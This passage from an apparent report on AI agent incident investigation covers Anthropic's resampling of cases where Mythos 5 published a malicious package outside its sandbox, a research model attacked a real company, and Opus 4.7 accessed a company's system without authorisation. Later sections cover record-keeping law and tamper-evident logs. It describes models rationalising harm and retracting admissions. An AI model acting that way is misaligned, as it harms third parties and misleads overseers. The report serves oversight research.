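Liu and colleagues warn that the links describe evidence in the visible log and do not establish causes inside the model that acted or assign responsibility to people. The method measures what influences the small models and never runs the model that acted, so it couldn't do either. Small models that behaved less like the acting model were sometimes better at tracing sources. The system seems to recover connections that a careful reader would accept, whether or not the acting model relied on them.

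### Re-running Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had both the transcripts of its incidents and the models involved, so it could test explanations directly. In its main method, which it calls resampling, staff cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited the evidence just before it, and had the same model continue from there many times. They then compared how often the model took the harmful action with and without the edit. In continuations of several turns, a Claude model simulated the results of tool calls. Another model graded what happened.

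The table gives the main results. The percentages for Mythos 5 are approximate because they come from a chart.

| Model and point in its transcript | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing a malicious package | None | Acted outside its test environment in about 45% of re-runs |
| | Signs that the internet was real | Still about 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
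| Research model, on recognising a real company | None | Backed off within ten turns in 5.5% |
| | A fictional company's name instead | 0% |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company's website | None | Interacted with the company's system in about 69% |
| | A registration record showing an established business | About 67% |
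| | A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23%, mostly just reading |
| | A message to the model forbidding access | 0% |

Anthropic doesn't say how many re-runs most of these rates are based on. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 re-runs of each version, so the difference between 69% and 67% would be a single run. The larger differences are much more convincing.

Staff also paused the transcripts and asked follow-up questions about what the models were doing. The answers depended partly on the wording. A model asked "What's going on?" often gave a different account from one asked whether it was on the real internet.

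### Mythos 5 and the simulation

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, as it wrote in its reasoning, evidence against that belief should have made the attack less likely. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of re-runs in which it acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. In one re-run, it wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and added, "proceeding regardless".

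The stated belief is therefore a poor explanation, though it was still relevant. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used the original route to upload the package. In 22% of those re-runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The results suggest that it would continue unless the evidence ruled out a simulation.

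Other tests suggest that the model could recognise the evidence but that its situation distorted its judgement. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so only three times. Staff also inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already under way.

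The model's answers to follow-up questions were no more dependable than its reasoning. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Telling the model that its answer was a private note raised the rate at which it acknowledged harm from 13% to 27%.

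When Mythos 5 admitted some risk, staff asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% when asked to justify continuing, despite having no new evidence. An investigator who questioned it only once could have got a very different answer depending on when and how they asked.

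### The research model's decision to stop

The unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. Someone reading only the original transcript would probably think the model showed good judgement, though late.

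The model might still have stopped attacking eventually. If each stretch of ten turns gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 turns. If its decisions were closely linked, a run that continued at first might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model's belief about whether the situation was real mattered more here than it did for Mythos 5. The model never backed off when the transcript contained a fictional company's name, but it always backed off when staff began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The second result is a little artificial because staff wrote the model's conclusion for it.

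Resampling also indicated that the lack of an acceptable way to quit probably contributed to the attack, which wasn't obvious from the model's reasoning. The model's original task had become impossible when the target machine shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every re-run within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

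When questioned about its bias, the research model admitted it more readily than Mythos 5 did. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it reversed its position and concluded that the internet was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not proceed against a target it knew was real, but in 210 of those 225 it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

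### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 wrote during the incident that it had reached a real company's website, and when asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no noticeable difference to its actions. It seems to have treated the company as having agreed to take part in the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched.

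A notice forbidding access cut the share of re-runs in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions only read data. A direct message forbidding access stopped the interactions completely. This supports Anthropic's view that the model acted because it thought it was allowed to.

However, a notice forbidding access corrects a mistaken belief about permission, but it is also a new instruction. Opus 4.7 may never have thought much about permission and simply obeyed when told to stop. In its reasoning during the re-runs, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When staff asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of answers. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. Its first answer looks more like an unexamined assumption than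 a considered belief.

### Signals from inside the models

Anthropic also looked for thoughts that the models had not written down. One tool produces ordinary-language descriptions of a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Another measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in the text accompanying 234 of its actions. The first tool detected a signal that the surroundings were real in 44 of these, or 19%. The second detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where the model was calling its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable passages. Both results fit the idea that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express.

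This evidence is weak because the first tool can produce made-up content and the second only scores single words. Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the first tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing in those answers, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text. The same signal appeared in ten of the 210 answers in which the research model had promised not to attack a real target and then carried on.

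Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or activations, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is hard to reconcile with its own results for Mythos 5, where it drew a wrong conclusion from the written reasoning in July and resampling helped correct the mistake. The written reasoning was much more useful for Opus 4.7, because the model wrote that the target was real and part of the exercise, and the re-runs were largely consistent with this. A model's written reasoning is best treated as a possible explanation to test, because it may be reliable for one model but not for another.

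### Using these methods in a real investigation

Benchmark judges know that the run failed, which investigators often do not. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs without knowing how they would end, and let the models replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the same failures fell from +45.2 points to +30.6, while three other models showed no clear change. Benchmarks also define failure as a wrong answer or an incomplete task, so an agent that finished its task by breaking into another company might count as a success.

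Resampling requires the original model, which outsiders often can't access. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion but no access to the model behind most of it. Another model may behave differently. Resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn only about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 held back every time. An investigator who substituted Opus 5 would wrongly conclude that an attack was unlikely from that point.

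Investigators also need everything that was in the model's context at the time. In very long runs, software replaces the earlier part of that context with a summary. After one such replacement, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects rose from almost zero to about 40%. To reproduce the model's situation, a record would therefore need to include the summaries as well as every action.

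Even an apparently perfect copy of an agent's environment can differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and carried out fixed actions without an AI model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Restoring that position fixed the problem. Investigators therefore have to compare re-runs with the original run, because re-runs can match one another without matching the original.

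An investigator also can't tell from re-run rates why a single run turned out as it did. If the notice forbidding access never caused an interaction, it would have prevented about two-thirds of Opus 4.7's interactions with the real company's system, and the other third would have happened anyway. The original run could belong to either group, so an investigator could say at most that a clear notice would probably have kept the agent out.

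## Rules on keeping records and on who may read them

Anthropic could re-run its models because it still had their transcripts and could use them freely. Outside investigators depend on records that others have kept and agree to share, and few laws yet govern record-keeping or access. The European Union has passed rules on automatic logs, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and won't cover most agents. The main American bills concern the companies that develop models rather than the people who run agents. The most detailed instructions on what to log come from researchers and are voluntary.

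### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise when the system may be dangerous, follow how it performs after sale, and monitor its operation.

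Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If an agent built like Claude Code were high-risk, its session log would be on the deployer's machine, and a default retention period of 30 days would be too short.

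The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Anthropic learned of its January 2026 incident about seven months afterwards, by which time a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them.

For the listed uses, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the applicable date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

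The Act also leaves the contents of a log mostly open. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, Article 12 mentions neither tool calls nor written reasoning. It also doesn't require a log to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's, so a company might comply with a log that mixes the two.

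### Whether the rules cover a coding agent

An ordinary coding agent almost certainly falls outside these articles. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and repairing software isn't one of the listed uses. Being able to delete a live database doesn't make an agent high-risk. Nor does writing a program that ranks job applicants, though the program itself may be high-risk. If a company has the agent rank the applicants itself, the logging duties would probably apply, and the company could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

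Critical infrastructure is harder to classify. The list includes safety components used in running electricity supplies and critical digital infrastructure. An agent that shuts down failing equipment on a power grid might qualify, but one that repairs the power company's billing software would not. The duties probably wouldn't have applied to any of the six disputed cases from ordinary use, not even the AWS outage, which affected a tool for tracking spending.

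Under a separate part of the Act, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models already have to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the definition of a serious incident fits such models badly. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so destroying data might not count.

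According to LawAI, the Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. That wording most naturally describes someone stealing a model, though it might also cover a model breaking into another company. It doesn't fit the PocketOS deletion well, because there an agent used a valid token to destroy its own user's data.

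### Withheld evidence and the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could affect more agents, because it treats software as a product whatever its purpose. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

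If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and other confidential information. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once someone has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

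Few of the public cases could have led to a claim, even if the directive had already applied. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face and PocketOS. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately. Damage to reputation, as in the attack on Scott Shambaugh, isn't covered unless it leads to a medically recognised psychological injury.

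### An invented claim without a session log

In this invented example, Marta Lind buys Tidybox, an agent that organises files on a home computer. Its maker, Foldwise, put it on the market in February 2027. Lind runs it in March and finds in May that 20 years of family photographs are missing. A recovery firm charges €1,800 to restore them. Tidybox kept its session log on Lind's computer and deleted it after 30 days, so Lind, the operator, has no log.

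Lind has a receipt for Tidybox and a system record showing that the photographs disappeared within one minute, while Tidybox was running. A court finds the claim plausible and orders Foldwise to disclose any copies of the agent's model calls from that day.

| What Foldwise has | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Copies that it refuses to disclose | The court presumes a defect, which Foldwise can try to disprove |
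| Copies showing that Lind asked for the folder to be deleted | The claim probably fails |
| Copies showing that the agent mistook the folder for duplicates | Lind has strong evidence of both the defect and its effect |
| No copies | Lind must rely on an obvious malfunction or on the difficulty of proof |

In the first row, the presumption concerns the product, not who deleted the photographs. Foldwise could still argue that someone else in the house deleted them by hand. Lind would answer that the timing fits, and that losing files is typical of a defective file organiser, which would help to establish the causal link.

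The last row shows a weakness in the directive. A company can't disclose a log it never kept, so a manufacturer that expects lawsuits may prefer to record less. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by treating a product as non-compliant if it lacks logging that the law requires. But no law requires a file organiser to keep logs, because it isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Lind could still win by pointing to the difficulty of proof, though how readily courts will accept that argument is unknown.

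The disclosure duty also applies only to parties to the case. If a photo shop had run Tidybox on Lind's pictures, Lind would normally sue Foldwise under the directive, so the disclosure order would not cover the shop's log. Lind would have to use other national rules to get it.

### American laws and bills

No general federal law in the United States requires operators to keep their agents' session logs. Some states regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to describe in a safety framework how they would respond to incidents, and that it creates a reporting system. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

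CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish such frameworks. A published framework helps in judging whether a company followed its own plan, but it doesn't give an investigator a record of what an agent did. The state laws also set a high threshold for reporting. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover models that deceive their developers.

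*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion in Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with agents' actions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes plans for incident reporting, more transparency and civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

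This liability rule would make attribution more important. A victim would have to show that an agent took the action and identify the company whose model it ran on. The parties might then argue about whether the action was unintended, which depends largely on the operator's instructions. If the operator had deleted the session log, the developer might claim that the operator ordered the harm. The developer might have kept its own copy of the instructions, but it might not. It's also not always clear who would count as a third party. Hugging Face would, but PocketOS was using the agent, so its car rental customers might have a better claim than PocketOS.

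The FRONTIER Act concentrates on catastrophes. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
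- loss of control of the model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A new official in the Commerce Department would receive reports of these incidents, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). The PocketOS deletion would not qualify, but the Hugging Face intrusion probably would, as loss of control. The false tool-call entries in OpenAI's transcripts are harder to classify. The fourth category excludes tests designed to produce deception, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the entries might count if they showed the necessary increase in risk.

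Senator Adam Schiff introduced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing scheme that would require approval before an advanced model is released. They mention liability for agents' actions only when discussing the SAFE AI Act. A licence could require developers to keep certain records, but it would be an indirect way to get operators to keep session logs.

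The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would go further on liability. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Victims could sue up to six years after discovering an injury. That would help people whose harm came to light slowly, but they would still need evidence that an agent caused it, and most session logs would no longer exist by then.

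### What researchers want companies to keep

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three types, then identify the records that could test for them. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a hostile web page or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out properly. Ezell and colleagues use this term without assuming that agents think as people do.

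An incident can have all three kinds of cause. The PocketOS deletion illustrates this, although the explanations in the table are only possibilities.

| Kind of cause | Possible example at PocketOS | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cursor's software let a destructive command through without asking anyone | Logs from that software, and a history of changes to it |
| Contextual | A token with full access was in an unrelated file | How the agent got the token, and what the token allowed |
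| Cognitive | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system | Its written reasoning and actions before the command |

Public accounts often describe the first two kinds of cause in general terms and leave readers to guess the third. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices don't show whether the model misclassified the instructions as the user's or classified them as hostile and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different repairs.

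For this reason, they want developers and deployers to keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and for the software around it, with times and session identifiers. Companies should also record each change to a model or its software, how an agent gained access to a tool, and the tool's state before and after use. A shopping agent's log, for example, should show what was already in the basket.

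By default, a company's incident report would contain only a redacted log, the exact version of the model and system, and basic information about the tools. Investigators could ask for the rest of the records if the incident seemed serious enough, and could get supervised access to the model if they needed to reconstruct events. This division is sensible, but it lets the company decide first what is relevant. At OpenAI, the first selection of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity, so investigators should at least be able to check a selection against other records.

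Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the work of logging among those who build, deploy and coordinate AI agents. Their report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Developers would build software that records inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and would give users a way to inspect these records. Deployers would adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them would keep the logs consistent across agents and organisations.

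The last duty would have been useful in the Hugging Face intrusion, in which hundreds of agents gave one another orders. But it assumes that someone runs the coordinating system, and those agents had set up their own message board. Logging rejected plans is also limited, because the software can record only plans the model writes down.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tamper-evidence or require a full record of decisions. Bengio and colleagues think regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, which is too optimistic about the Act.

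### METR's case for independent investigators

People outside the company under investigation also need to be able to read the records. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

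METR wants investigators to find out what an agent did, whether it deceived anyone or worked with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove it. Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved. They would also search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

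Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents supports the case for this level of access, because it relied on re-runs and training records as well as transcripts, but the reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion could not run the model that did most of the damage.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests using a narrower inquiry to release basic facts sooner. Its proposal also relies on companies to invite investigators in, which is a harder problem. External safety auditors may offer an alternative. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. But an auditor who checks a company's procedures won't necessarily see the transcripts of a particular incident.

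### Objections to keeping and sharing logs

Privacy is the best reason to limit how long companies keep logs. A session log can contain anything that passes through an agent's tools, including medical details and messages from people who never agreed to deal with an AI. Ezell and colleagues propose anonymised user identifiers, redacted reports, and a short default retention period that companies extend when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's practice of deleting customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default but keeping them for up to two years after detecting a breach of its rules.

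An extension works only if someone notices the harm in time. Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after an agent submitted it, and a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions. Some customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may prevent a full investigation, and suggest restricting who can get them.

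Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because a company can show evidence to investigators without publishing it. It can let them work on its premises or use a restricted connection to the model. The product liability rules let courts protect confidential evidence, and the July FRONTIER text allows redactions but requires developers to justify them. But someone other than the company should be able to reject a redaction. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could remove any non-public information.

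Logs can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs may contain sensitive inputs and tool settings, so companies must secure them separately. An agent's log may include working passwords, and agents used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face. Before saving a log, software can replace each password with a short code that shows which credential the agent used. Cryptographic methods can reveal whether someone has altered a log, but they don't by themselves keep its contents secret.

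Storing text logs is cheap. A company that runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, with five megabytes of logs per session, would accumulate about 900 gigabytes in six months. Storing that much would cost roughly $18 a month at two cents per gigabyte, and deleting logs after 30 days would save about $15 of that. Agents that save screenshots could need a hundred times as much space, and a company hosting models for millions of customers would pay far more. Most operators, though, would probably spend more on the staff time needed to protect the logs, redact them and answer requests.

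## Designs for records that separate people from agents and resist alteration

Session logs, however long they are kept, can't establish who did what if people and agents share an account or if the operator can change the logs unnoticed. Giving people and agents separate identities and marking code better can help with shared accounts, and linking log entries with hashes can expose later changes.

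### Agent accounts and recorded approvals

GitLab, a rival of GitHub, runs its agents under what it calls a composite identity. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the log lists a service account (an account for software) as the author of each event in a session, and also records the user ID, name and username of the person who started the session. An investigator can therefore see that an agent acted, and which person it acted for, without opening the transcript.

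Microsoft records approvals of its Azure agent's actions as separate events. The nine event types include `AgentToolExecution` for tool calls, `AgentHandoff` for work that one agent passes to another, and `ApprovalDecision` for a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action. All events from one request share a trace identifier, so an investigator can look for the approval that came before a particular command.

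Together, these fields could have distinguished among the 86 approvals under Manji's account at Bashi AI. The table applies the fields to three hypothetical approvals, all of which GitHub would have recorded as Manji's.

| What happened | Author of the event | Person who started the session | Approval event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manji approved the change by hand | Manji | Not applicable | Not applicable |
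| Manji decided, and an agent session submitted the approval | Agent's service account | Manji | Approved by a person |
| The agent session decided and submitted the approval | Agent's service account | Manji | None |

The last two rows differ only in the approval event. GitLab's fields show only who started the session, so an investigator who had no other records might wrongly conclude that Manji made both decisions.

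A missing approval event can also be ambiguous, because Manji might have told the session at the start to approve anything that passed its tests. A field like the one in Microsoft's incident records, which shows whether the agent handled the incident in `autonomous` or `review` mode, would help. A command with no approval event would be normal in autonomous mode, but in review mode it would suggest a fault or a way round the check.

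These designs don't work if the agent uses a person's login. When a GitLab session runs on a user's own token, GitLab records that user as the author and omits the extra fields. Agents at Bashi AI worked through Manji's account, so the company would also have had to keep them from using Manji's login.

By default, GitLab doesn't store these events. Someone with the right role has to turn storage on, and a company that runs its own AI gateway won't see any events until it sets the gateway to forward them. Microsoft turns logging on automatically, but its documentation doesn't list a field for the approver's name, and a company with several administrators would need one.

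### The Linux kernel's rule on marking AI assistance

Separate accounts help less when a developer edits and submits code that an agent wrote. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried requiring a mark on such code in 2026 and dropped the requirement within the year.

Linux kernel developers debated in 2025 whether each patch, or proposed change, should record the tool used to make it. Most favoured the idea, according to LWN, a news site about Linux. One of them, Cook, came to think the record would be useful if anyone ever had to find every patch that a particular tool had made. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information mattered only during review and that a permanent record of it was "just free advertising".

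They adopted a rule that AI-assisted patches should carry a trailer such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`, which names the agent and the model version. Leaving it out might impede acceptance, according to the kernel's guide to submitting patches. The kernel's automatic checker at first treated the new trailer as an error, so the developer Sasha Levin changed it to accept the trailer and warn if the format was wrong. The checker still couldn't warn about a missing trailer, because it couldn't detect whether someone had used AI.

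On 1 July, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names advertised companies' products and added little useful information. Corbet (2026) recalled that the developers had wanted the names so they could find commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against a model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. The shorter trailer allowed neither search, but Corbet wasn't sure that either would ever prove useful and accepted the change.

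The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the trailer. In a message quoted by Pinchart (2026), Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the trailer advertised AI companies, and that nobody was clear on why the kernel project collected the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to get people to follow the rule instead. In a message quoted by Layton (2026), Kroah-Hartman wrote that he didn't care which model the trailer named and only wanted reviewers to know when they were looking at AI-assisted code.

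Pinchart suggested describing the help instead, as in `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases` (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). This would be more useful to an investigator than a bare `LLM`, because it would distinguish a patch whose tests were written by a model from one whose faulty line was. But it would depend just as much on contributors' honesty. In another reply on the mailing list, a developer pointed out that contributors can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and that nobody can prove otherwise.

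By October the figures supported Layton's position. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the next kernel version carried the trailer, although developers probably used AI far more widely. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Levin proposed removing it, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed.

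Pinchart wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, responded that the kernel would not have "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs. That is an argument against banning AI, but a weak one against disclosure, since a developer can use a tool freely and still say so.

In September, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation still included a request for the trailer, but by early November the documentation no longer mentioned it. According to LWN, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but suggest explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

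LPAR, a personal blog, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. The objection is fair, because an investigator who traces a faulty line to its commit will then have to look for the original message too. But the kernel has lost less than LPAR suggests, because only a tenth of commits had trailers, so a missing trailer already proved very little.

In the Linux kernel, only a person may add the `Signed-off-by` trailer. By adding it, they certify that they have the right to submit the code and accept full responsibility for it. An investigator can therefore still find out who took responsibility for a change, even if they can't tell who wrote it.

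Unmarked agent work may also become harder to recognise. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that the kernel project has a budget for AI models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages. The detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested relied heavily on commit messages and were already weak.

### Automatic checks and records for individual lines

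A small project can enforce stricter rules than the Linux kernel can. Idaho National Laboratory develops TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion equipment. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used coding agents to add two test cases to it. The team's rules require each commit to record how much AI contributed and in what way, with a log of the session attached.

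Bhave and colleagues put these rules in an instruction file, but the agents sometimes overlooked it in long sessions. They therefore recommend a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it accepts a commit. The hook can copy the session log into the commit, so this step doesn't depend on the agent following the file. An agent with shell access could still use a Git option to skip the hook, so Bhave and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they describe such hooks as outside the agent's decisions. A check on the server that receives the code would be harder to avoid.

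Tracing a single line of code requires a more detailed record than a commit trailer. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification published in January, defines a record that lists ranges of lines in each file. The record can label each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, and link to the conversation that produced the code. To trace line 50 of a file, an investigator would run `git blame`, open the record for the commit it identifies, and look for the range that contains line 50.

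A valid record under Cursor's specification needs only a version, an identifier, a time and a list of files, so it can omit the model, the conversation and even the commit. Implementers must also decide where to store the records and what to do when developers combine commits. A record can include a hash of each range of lines, which helps to find the same lines after someone moves them, but editing the lines changes the hash. The specification's examples use MurmurHash, which is quick to calculate but offers no protection against deliberate forgery.

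agentdiff, an open-source tool, fills some of these gaps. It connects to several coding agents and writes a signed record into the repository with the agent, the model, part of the prompt and the exact lines. A squashed commit gets a new identifier, so agentdiff gives each record an identifier of its own. The record survives the squash, though someone still has to match its lines to the new commit.

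If the signing key is on the developer's laptop, though, the developer or an agent with access to the laptop could sign a false record. A signature from a separate service that had monitored the session would be better evidence.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A signature on each record doesn't reveal that someone has deleted a record. A hash chain can, because it links every entry to the one before it. Each entry's hash covers both the previous hash and the new entry:

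hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

This example uses simple arithmetic in place of a real hash function. An agent makes four payments. Starting from 0, each hash is computed by multiplying the previous hash by seven, adding the payment in dollars, and keeping the last three digits. Someone later changes the second payment from $900 to $90.

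| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 040 | $40 | 040 |
| 2 | $900 | 180 | $90 | 370 |
| 3 | $25 | 285 | $25 | 615 |
| 4 | $60 | 055 | $60 | 365 |

For the original second entry, 7 × 40 + 900 = 1,180, so its hash is 180. With the altered payment, 7 × 40 + 90 = 370. If the forger changes only the payment, the stored hash of 180 no longer matches. If the forger also changes the hash to 370, the third entry no longer matches, because its stored hash is 285 and the calculation now gives 615.

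A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes. The hashes then match the altered entries, so nobody who has only that log can detect the change. But if an auditor had saved the latest hash, 055, on another computer, it would not match the new value of 365. The auditor would know that someone had changed the log, but would need a copy of the earlier hashes or of the original log to find out which entry was changed.

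Someone could easily cheat the arithmetic in this example by also changing the third payment to $695, which would bring its hash back to 285 and the final hash back to 055. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which finding such a replacement is practically impossible.

An outside copy of the log's latest hash protects only the entries written before the copy was made. If an auditor collects the hash once a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite new entries.

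### Agent Flight Recorder

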